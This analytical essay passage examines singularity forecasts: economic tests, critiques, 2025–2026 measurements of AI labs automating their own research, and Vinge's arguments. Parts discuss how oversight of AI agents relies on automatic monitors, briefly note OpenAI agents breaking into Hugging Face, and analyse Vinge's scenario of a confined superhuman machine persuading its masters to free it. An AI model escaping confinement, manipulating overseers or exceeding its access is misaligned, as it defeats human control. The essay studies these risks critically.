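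The first point is good evidence that algorithms can improve faster than hardware, at least on a well-defined problem. The second is weak, because a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand, and the genome works only inside a developing body with an environment to learn from.

Neither side described the route that AI took. Engineers got machines to write, program and prove theorems by training large networks on enormous amounts of data, without resolving most of the brain's complexity. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it did not hold AI back in the way Allen and Greaves expected. This supports Kurzweil's date more than his original reasons for it.

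### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus worked out what signs should already be visible if cheap computing were about to make economic growth accelerate without limit. He then looked for those signs in mostly American statistics, instead of fitting one curve.

His tests concern substitution, both of computing for other goods and of machines for workers. Suppose the price of computing halves. If buyers respond by using three times as much, they spend 50% more on it, and the fastest-improving part of the economy becomes a larger part of the whole. If they use only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less. Slow-moving sectors such as housing and personal care then take up more of the economy and hold its growth down, however much computers improve. In production,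 machines have to replace workers, not merely assist them. In that case capital should take a growing share of national income, the stock of capital should grow faster than output, and productivity should speed up.

Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Spending had not shifted towards information goods in the way the hypothesis requires, and productivity growth had not accelerated. Capital's share of income had risen, and so had the share of information technology within capital, as expected before a singularity. But both were rising so slowly that extending the trends put the event many decades off, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

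The 2021 version reached the same conclusion, but its data predate the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so they don't show how later AI systems have affected the economy. National productivity figures also lag, so machines could speed up research inside a few AI companies for some time before the figures changed. Nordhaus's test is still the right kind, because it examines the mechanisms that would have to drive the acceleration. A similar check on population growth would have revealed the doomsday equation's failure decades before it was visible in the total population.

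However, even a new negative result would be weak evidence about danger, because a system could become capable of serious harm before it accounted for a large share of national income.

### The charge of religion

Some critics think the curves are beside the point because an old hope attracts people to the singularity. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had reproduced the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In that pattern, people suffer in a corrupt world and in failing bodies, history moves towards an unstoppable transformation, and the faithful then live for ever in perfected bodies. In Kurzweil and Moravec's version, they live in computers. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) finds that people still hope technology will mend the world, extend the life of the body and free the mind from it.

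Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make a related but more political charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that their promise of utopia is used to justify a race to build general-purpose AI while the companies involved harm people alive today. They would prefer systems built for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly.

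Kurzweil responded in his 2005 book that being a singularitarian is a matter of understanding, not faith. A believer would say the same, so this response is weak. A better reply is that an idea's appeal does not settle whether it is true. People have longed for flight as long as they have longed for eternal life, and flight turned out to be possible. The doomsday equation had an apocalyptic title and an exact day of reckoning, but it was falling birth rates that refuted it.

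Geraci's comparison is still useful as a warning about bias. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, and he has written openly about trying to live long enough for medicine to keep him alive indefinitely. That gives him an obvious reason to prefer an early date, so it is sensible to check his thresholds and choice of data carefully. The political charge needs a separate answer, since Gebru and Torres could be right about who benefits from talk of the singularity whether or not it is coming. Neither charge applies especially well to people who expect the machines to kill everyone, and the religious comparison is weak there because apocalypses, however destructive, usually save somebody.

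### A date without a danger

The growth von Foerster projected would itself be disastrous, because the population would go to infinity and too many people in a finite space would be, in the paper's phrase, "squeezed to death". Kurzweil projects growth in computation, and a billionfold increase in computation is not in itself bad for anyone. His warnings about engineered viruses, self-replicating robots and hostile AI therefore depend on separate arguments about what people or machines might do with the new powers.

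A date can still matter for planning. A control method that takes twenty years to develop will come too late if human-level AI arrives in 2029, but it may be ready in time if human-level AI arrives in 2070.

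## AI laboratories automating their own research, 2025–2026

Nordhaus looked for an economic singularity in national statistics, where it would show up late. An AI company should notice one earlier, because AI research is among the first kinds of work that its systems could speed up. In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started".

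Altman's evidence was modest. Scientists said that AI made them two or three times as productive, and AI companies could use their systems to look for better algorithms. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and acknowledged that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help. He expected slower feedback loops to add to this, as revenue from AI paid for more data centres and robots began to build other robots. He thought living through these changes would feel manageable, since people get used to each advance and progress follows "one smooth curve".

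Altman uses a term from each of Yudkowsky's three schools, so his account contains the conflicts between them. For instance, he places the world past the event horizon, yet forecasts robots at work by about 2027 and abundant energy in the 2030s. His remarks about research are easier to test. He wrote that the rate of progress would obviously be quite different if people could do a decade's worth of research in a year, a tenfold speed-up. This raises the questions of how close the laboratories are to that rate and whether a speed-up of any size would lead to further ones.

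### When automated research speeds itself up

Like "singularity", "recursive self-improvement" has several meanings. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation in California that tests AI systems, notes that some people use the phrase for any feedback from AI into AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that involves no people. Altman's larval version fits the first meaning. An intelligence explosion needs faster-than-exponential growth, and economists have worked out a condition for feedback to produce it.

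Software efficiency is the amount of capability that developers get out of a given amount of computing. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research put into it doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency lets developers run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, because the easier improvements have already been made, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long.

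| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Each doubling comes sooner than the last if r is above 1, but progress slows if r is below 1, even though machines do all the work. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how quickly improvements get harder, and r expresses that disagreement as a quantity people can try to measure.

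The measurements so far do not settle whether progress would accelerate or stall. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites estimates of r from 0.8 to 3.5 by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field. Forethought researchers Davidson and Houlden put r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling of efficiency would take almost three times as long as the one before, and progress would soon stall. At 3.6, if the first doubling took six months, efficiency would reach its physical limits in little more than a year.

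In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) get an r of about 1, which implies steady growth, by assuming that software efficiency and research input (staff and the computing they use for experiments) have both been tripling every year. They also cite another published estimate that efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. Using that estimate in the same formula would raise r to about 2.1, which implies explosive growth.

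Besides improving software, AI could design better chips, and AI and robots together could build more chip factories. Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by how many of these feedback loops it takes to keep progress accelerating.

| Kind of explosion | What AI has to improve | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective computing |
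|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | Software and chip design | Many months, to make the new chips | About 75% | 10¹⁸ times |
| Full-stack | Software, chip design and chip production | Years, to build factories | About 90% | 10²³ times |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough. The percentages are conditional on AI having already taken over all the work in question, and they don't account for regulation or war. Even so, the table shows that an r below 1 for software would rule out a software explosion but not a slower one that includes hardware. The difference matters for safety, because a full-stack explosion would require mines, factories and robots that everyone could see, while a software explosion could take place inside one company on the chips it already had.

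### What the companies have measured

The usual measures of capability growth don't show whether people or AI did the research. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model, but only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate. In spring 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers measurements beyond that length unreliable with its current tasks.

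The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Progress sped up in 2024, but since then the best public models have gained a steady 14 or 15 points a year. The writer Ramez Naam's September 2026 article *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* discussed similar evidence and interpreted the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Steady gains fit Altman's smooth curve and are poor evidence that runaway self-improvement has begun.

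In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which grades how automated research tasks are, from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means level 4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at that level or higher, and none was at level 5.

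This is a fast change, but Anthropic compiled the index from its own Slack messages and documents and used its own models to rate them. The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% in no time and everything else took as long as before, the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human review became the bottleneck.

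OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Researchers evidently find the systems worth using, but the spending doesn't show how much the systems speed up their research.

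Asking the researchers doesn't help much either. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was low, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions (METR 2026).

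### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic had earlier found that its pace of progress had not doubled in any sustained way. The best evidence that this has changed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and had access to data on training, computing and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

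The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that this was not because training compute had grown faster. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting people.

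In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points to models that Anthropic had not released to explain how its pace could have doubled while the public index rose steadily. The public models alone could still support the view that progress jumped once in spring 2026 and was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's estimate was 1.7 in a document on one of its released models, and the unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Critics such as Naam could therefore have read the public record correctly and still missed what was happening inside the company.

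There are also reasons to discount the figure. It covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade automatically, and these may be the easiest to improve on. METR also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Mowshowitz cites the report as a reason to expect full recursive self-improvement, perhaps within a year, but he himself calls this a naive extrapolation, and it rests on only one year of faster growth.

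Outsiders can check very little of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and companies in that position benefit from a reputation for rapid progress. METR's judgement is more credible than Anthropic's would be because METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though METR does depend on AI companies for access.

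METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A faster pace of research is compatible with a low present risk because it describes how quickly things are changing, not their current state.

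### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubled pace is far short of Altman's decade of research in a year, but it could be the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as one that would continue without any growth in staff or computing. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1: how much a gain in capability adds to research, how much a gain in software efficiency adds to capability, and r.

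Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch index and take r to be 1. They estimate the third number at 6.5 from past models, so for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Engineers at Anthropic later said AI made them four times as productive, which is roughly 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

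With 9% a point, the product of the three numbers is a little under 0.6, which is below the threshold. As in Yudkowsky's chain reaction below an average of one, the gains die out, but only after adding up to about 2.4 times the original gain. If staff and computing keep growing at a steady rate, a loop of this strength could in time more than double the pace of progress, which would then level off. METR's doubling therefore doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model and adds the converse, that a loop can pass the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate.

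The loop is probably getting stronger. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as without AI, double what they had reported for its predecessor a few months earlier. If research speed had doubled as a result, and the new model were less than about five points better than the old one, the gain would be more than 15% per point. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, and a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. But the threshold could be near if the answers were even partly right.

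Bottlenecks could still slow the loop. In 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went into the final training of models, and the rest went into experiments. AI researchers who think faster will still have to wait for experiments to finish. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a "growth spurt", in which AI improves only one part of a process. If two steps each use half of the computing and AI reduces one of them to almost none, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and had little confidence in its conclusion.

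The loop might also work only in fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Systems could then become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at running a business or judging which research is worth doing. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It would fit poorly with Good's definition of an intelligence explosion, which required a machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities.

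### What researchers expected

Surveys show that AI researchers have long disagreed about the intelligence explosion. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading conferences about the argument that, once AI did nearly all research, feedback would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. When Grace's group asked again in 2023, slightly more than half gave it at least an even chance. The question was conditional on AI already doing nearly all research, so a respondent could agree with the argument and still expect no such acceleration for a century.

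In August 2025, METR ran a small, shorter-term forecasting study on effective computing, which combines the growth of hardware with that of software efficiency. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 8%. Fifteen months later, METR estimated a doubling at one company, with a tripling at the top of the range. The earlier forecasts now look low, although the two measures differ and the later estimate covers only one company. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

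In May 2026, Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. He has better information than most of the people surveyed, but also a large financial interest in the answer.

### Two arguments for danger

A self-sustaining loop would be dangerous mainly because of its speed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it could fit several generations of progress into a short period, leaving less time to set up safeguards. A company or government with a small lead could also end up far ahead of everyone else. This argument depends on all the uncertain quantities above, and it is much weaker if r is well below 1 or experiments remain slow.

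The argument from capability growth requires only that capabilities steadily outpace safeguards, even without a self-improvement loop. Safeguards that depend on measuring a system's capabilities will be late if the measurements are late. METR's time horizons are a small example of this problem. Within a few years, models became too capable for the test, and METR can't confidently estimate how far the best models' time horizons now exceed sixteen hours.

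Oversight inside the companies is a larger example. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reached a person. This may be a sensible use of people's time, but AI does nearly all the checking of AI, so the value of the oversight depends on how reliable the automatic checkers are. If the number of agents grows tenfold, people will have to read ten times as many transcripts or review a smaller share.

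In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research went to safety work. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports the company's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without much computing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes tracking directly whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, and whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps pace.

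Like Good's argument, both of these leave open whether the systems will do what their makers want. Evidence on that has to come from elsewhere, such as the incident in July when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

The best-known call of 2026 to slow AI development relies mainly on the argument that safeguards are lagging behind capabilities. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes his request to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Amodei also wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen, which makes his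 case more urgent, but his proposals would be just as reasonable if AI were progressing quickly without it.

Anthropic's June article relies more on the idea of a self-sustaining loop. It links the risk of losing control to systems that can fully build their own successors, and it calls for a way to slow or pause development worldwide that every party could verify. A September paper by more than twenty researchers, including Clark, the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, combines the two arguments. They mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such extrapolations don't depend on a self-sustaining loop, although automated research on that scale would help create one.

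President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, argued that companies would set a safe pace on their own. That is harder to believe given METR's figures, which show that Anthropic had roughly doubled its own pace by the time its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. Anthropic may have been sincere but unwilling to slow down alone, in which case every other company has the same reason not to slow down voluntarily.

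### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject both arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to change the world over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes could cause serious harm, as in medicine.

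The same delays are their main answer to fears about control. They argue that an AI system will have to prove reliable in minor decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, so its faults should show up while the stakes are low. They would rather make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse than restrict the technology for fear of a superintelligence. Restrictions, they argue, would concentrate AI in a few hands and leave everyone else more exposed when something went wrong.

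So far the economy looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. METR's findings at Anthropic don't contradict this, because economic figures lag behind research, as Nordhaus's did.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits AI companies much less well. The share of Anthropic's AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months, and Anthropic didn't have to persuade customers or satisfy many outside rules. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that quick adoption in one unusual industry won't speed up adoption in others. That is a good answer about jobs and economic growth but a weaker one about control, because an agent with access to a company's computers can do damage before anyone outside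 the company uses it.

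## Vinge's claim that humans will not understand their successors

Better evidence could help METR narrow its estimate of Anthropic's pace, but Vernor Vinge expected a difficulty that such evidence would not remove. In a January 1983 column for *Omni* magazine, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He expected the change that followed to be as "impenetrable" as the centre of a black hole, and the world to pass "far beyond our understanding".

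Vinge, a fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, first used the term "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at a conference of AI researchers. He later told the magazine *Locus* that after human-level machines arrived, "the creative impetus would not be from us", and so events would be "in some sense unknowable". Vinge attributed this to minds more intelligent than human ones, whereas he thought von Neumann had meant that ordinary technical progress might outrun what people could know.

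This reasoning is incomplete. People can learn how a bicycle works without having invented it, so Vinge needs to explain why they could not also learn how a more intelligent mind's inventions work.

### A problem for science-fiction writers

Vinge had come across the problem as a young author. His 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee whom scientists raise to human intelligence and connect to a huge database. He wanted to follow it with a story about the first human to receive the same treatment. The editor John W. Campbell rejected the idea, telling him, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

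By 1983 Vinge thought that any realistic future more than a century away would contain minds that no author could portray. He wrote that to keep such a world intelligible, "one needs a nuclear war in between". He used other devices in his own novels. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke, in *Vernor Vinge* (2003), that he had divided the galaxy of *A Fire Upon the Deep* into zones so that he could limit progress in each. According to Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet*, he set *A Deepness in the Sky* in a universe where computers can never pass a certain level.

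Other authors evidently felt the same pressure. Reason's *Superhuman Imagination* reports that many leading science-fiction writers had become unwilling to speculate more than twenty years ahead. But these writers read one another, so their agreement is weak evidence about the future. Novelists also have an unusually demanding task, because they must write a character's thoughts and dialogue. Predicting an outcome can require less understanding, as when a client expects her barrister's speech to help her case even though she could never have written it.

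### The 1993 argument

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned the column into a full argument for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four routes:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
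- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge regarded the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but all four would have suffered if hardware had stopped improving. He acknowledged that the first three depended largely on better hardware, and in notes from 2003 that appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the biological route did too, indirectly.

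Vinge also based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years because his friend Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent three decades promising results within the next thirty years.

Participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed about how much hardware a mind requires. Most expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave computers of the time short by a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every two years, closing that gap would take about 66 years, until 2058. Vinge thought that if the minority was right, the singularity might never come, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed to keep hardware improving.

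Vinge still held to his dates in 2003 and in the notes for a later talk (Vinge, 2010). He died in 2024, and the window has about four years left. The 2010 notes describe the event as the creation of beings who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". OpenAI's automated research intern, which still often needs human help, doesn't meet that standard. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) called the story of the singularity simple and wrong, and identified exponential technological growth as the story's starting point. His criticism applies more to Vinge's dates than to his claim about understanding, which could be just as true of a machine built in 2130.

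Vinge next argues that once superhuman minds drive progress, they will produce still more intelligent minds in less time. This is Good's intelligence explosion, but Vinge supports it with a comparison from evolution. Animals usually adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each change has to be tested in the world. People can ask "what if?" and test the answer in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations even faster would make the future as different from the human past as people are from other animals.

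The change might surprise even the researchers who caused it. Vinge imagines them protesting that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they were only adjusting some parameters. He admits he can offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two later, and he chooses the rise of humankind.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhuman intelligence. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind, which no amount of extra speed would produce. To illustrate the difference, he imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result.

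The distinction matters because a person with enough time could still follow the conclusions of a fast human mind, however formidable it was. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed weak superhumanity, and that strong superhumanity was the better guide to life after the singularity.

The dog example shows that there was at least one threshold below the human level, but it leaves open whether there is another above it, and so whether strong superhumanity exists. A thousand years of human thought has produced calculus, genetics and computers, which nobody at the start could have described, so extra time does help a mind that can write things down and build on them. But a dog doesn't know what it is missing, and people might be equally unaware of a threshold above their own.

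Vinge describes some features of strongly superhuman minds. They would exchange information far faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and a single self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. A human reader can understand this description, strange as it is, but Vinge cannot give any sense of what such a mind would think about.

### From animals to people

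Vinge's argument relies heavily on the comparison with animals, and he returned to it often. In one talk he compared his speculation about software after the singularity to a tadpole's speculation about the management of wetlands. In another he said that events after the singularity were "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

The SF Encyclopedia records the objection that earlier versions of the same culture could not have predicted the present world of phones and networks. If failure to predict is enough, singularities have already happened. Vinge's comparison with explaining opera to a flatworm, which nobody can do, suggests an answer. A farmer from 1500 could not have foreseen a telephone, but a patient teacher could explain one to him in an afternoon. So Vinge's claim has to be that people could not understand the new world even with a teacher, which is much stronger than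 the claim that they cannot predict it.

The animal comparison gives only limited support to this stronger claim. A flatworm has no language for understanding an explanation, while people have language, mathematics and a long record of learning ideas that seemed impossible at first. Flatworms also didn't design humans, whereas people will build at least the first superhuman machines, choose how to train them, and be able to run experiments on them. These advantages make a partial loss of understanding more likely than a total one, though they could shrink quickly if the machines designed their own successors or gave dishonest explanations.

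Vinge made both a stronger and a weaker version of this claim. He told Blaschke that the world after the singularity was "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, said only that it was "intrinsically less knowable" than earlier advances. He made the flatworm comparison two years later, so he had not simply become more cautious with age. That comparison can support only the 2005 version.

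In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo quotes, he also used the comparison to argue that a takeoff could happen within hours, since humans could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals. But the rise of humans took many thousands of years, so it suggests only that the next change could be much faster than the last, not that it could happen within hours. His other example was the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet in minutes in 2003. Slammer only had to copy itself, though, and copying a program is much easier than improving one.

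### Tools, confinement and rules

Good had hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence. He wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines, either physically or with built-in rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge argues that physical confinement would fail. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Five minutes for the masters would be nearly ten years for the prisoner, who could use the time to compose helpful advice that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

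The prisoner's speed is a limited advantage because his masters' answers arrive slowly. An hour's wait for a reply would last more than a century by his own clock. He would have plenty of time to plan but little new information to plan with. Masters who accepted only results they could check, such as mathematical proofs, would be harder to manipulate. But they would also get far less use out of the machine, and competition would tempt them to ask for more. Vinge is probably right that the machine can't be both perfectly confined and fully used.

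The example also depends on an unstated premise that the machine wants to escape. A human prisoner wants to leave, and anyone who imagines being the prisoner automatically assumes that wish. A machine might have no such wish, or might have one for its own reasons, and the argument needs to explain which is the case.

The rules Vinge had in mind were the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws, which forbid robots to harm people. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. This is plausible when a rule forbids something profitable and the harm falls on other people, but less so when the harm falls on the owner. A bank would pay more for a machine that reliably followed instructions than for a somewhat more able one that might drain its accounts.

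### Whether anyone could stop

Vinge's claim of inevitability is conditional: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that work would continue even if every government understood the threat and deeply feared it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. In his view, a country that bans such an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first.

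This argument conflicts with his claim that the machine would not be a tool. A country gains little by being the first to build something that nobody controls. Suppose that a controllable machine is worth A to the country that builds it, that loss of control costs every country D, and that the chance of losing control is p. If the rival holds back, building is worth

(1 − p)A − pD

and holding back is worth zero. The country therefore does better to hold back whenever p is greater than A/(A + D). If the disaster would be nine times as bad as the prize is good, that means any chance above 10%.

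If a country's rival is going to build superhuman AI anyway, both countries face the danger regardless, so the first may as well compete to build it too, unless a second project would add much to the danger. The outcome therefore depends on whether each side can check that the other has stopped. Fear alone would not stop them, as Vinge says, but fear combined with reliable inspection might. In June 2026, Anthropic tried to meet this condition by proposing a slowdown that every party could verify.

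Vinge could make a better argument from his own scenario, in which researchers are only adjusting parameters when the decisive change occurs. If nobody can tell which advance will be the last safe one, each will look like an ordinary improvement, and a government will have no obvious point at which to stop. This makes a halt difficult but not impossible, since a government could stop early and give up some safe advances.

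The worst case Vinge describes is an arms race between two countries with rival secret projects. In his 2003 notes, he imagined the equivalent of decades of espionage taking place in the last few hours, and people surrendering all control to "some very destructive goals".

Vinge thought people could still influence the singularity by choosing the conditions in which it began, just as small things can set off an avalanche. But if competition defeats every restraint that puts its adopters at a disadvantage, only measures that benefit their adopters will survive, and Vinge suggested one.

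### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge used "intelligence amplification" to mean technology that helps people, or groups of people, think better. He thought it was already happening, though most of its developers hadn't noticed. In 1993 he guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also expected amplification to be much easier than pure AI, because the human brain had already evolved solutions to the hardest problems.

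Vinge's proposals for amplifying human intelligence were mostly practical, and included tournaments for teams of people and chess computers, better software for group work, and implants that could help stroke victims communicate even at 100 bits per second. He considered the internet the fastest-moving project. Companies already had commercial reasons to pursue much of this work, so it did not depend on anyone's restraint. In a talk at the 2005 Accelerating Change conference, he said that amplification might not slow the transition but could let researchers keep up with it and exercise some thoughtful control.

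Vinge had hoped to find a clearly safer path and admitted he had not. A reviewer of the 1993 essay warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge's friend Mike Gannis feared the "millions of years of bloody baggage" that people carry from evolution, and thought a machine designed from scratch might be less destructive. Vinge accepted the point. Since nobody could ban secret military research, he wanted public research to continue and to benefit as many people as possible.

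Gannis may be right that a designed mind could be kinder than a human one, but somebody would have to design it that way. People at least have familiar motives, and societies have long experience of restraining them. Vinge presents a choice between successors with known faults and successors whose faults are not yet known, and he gives no strong reason to prefer either.

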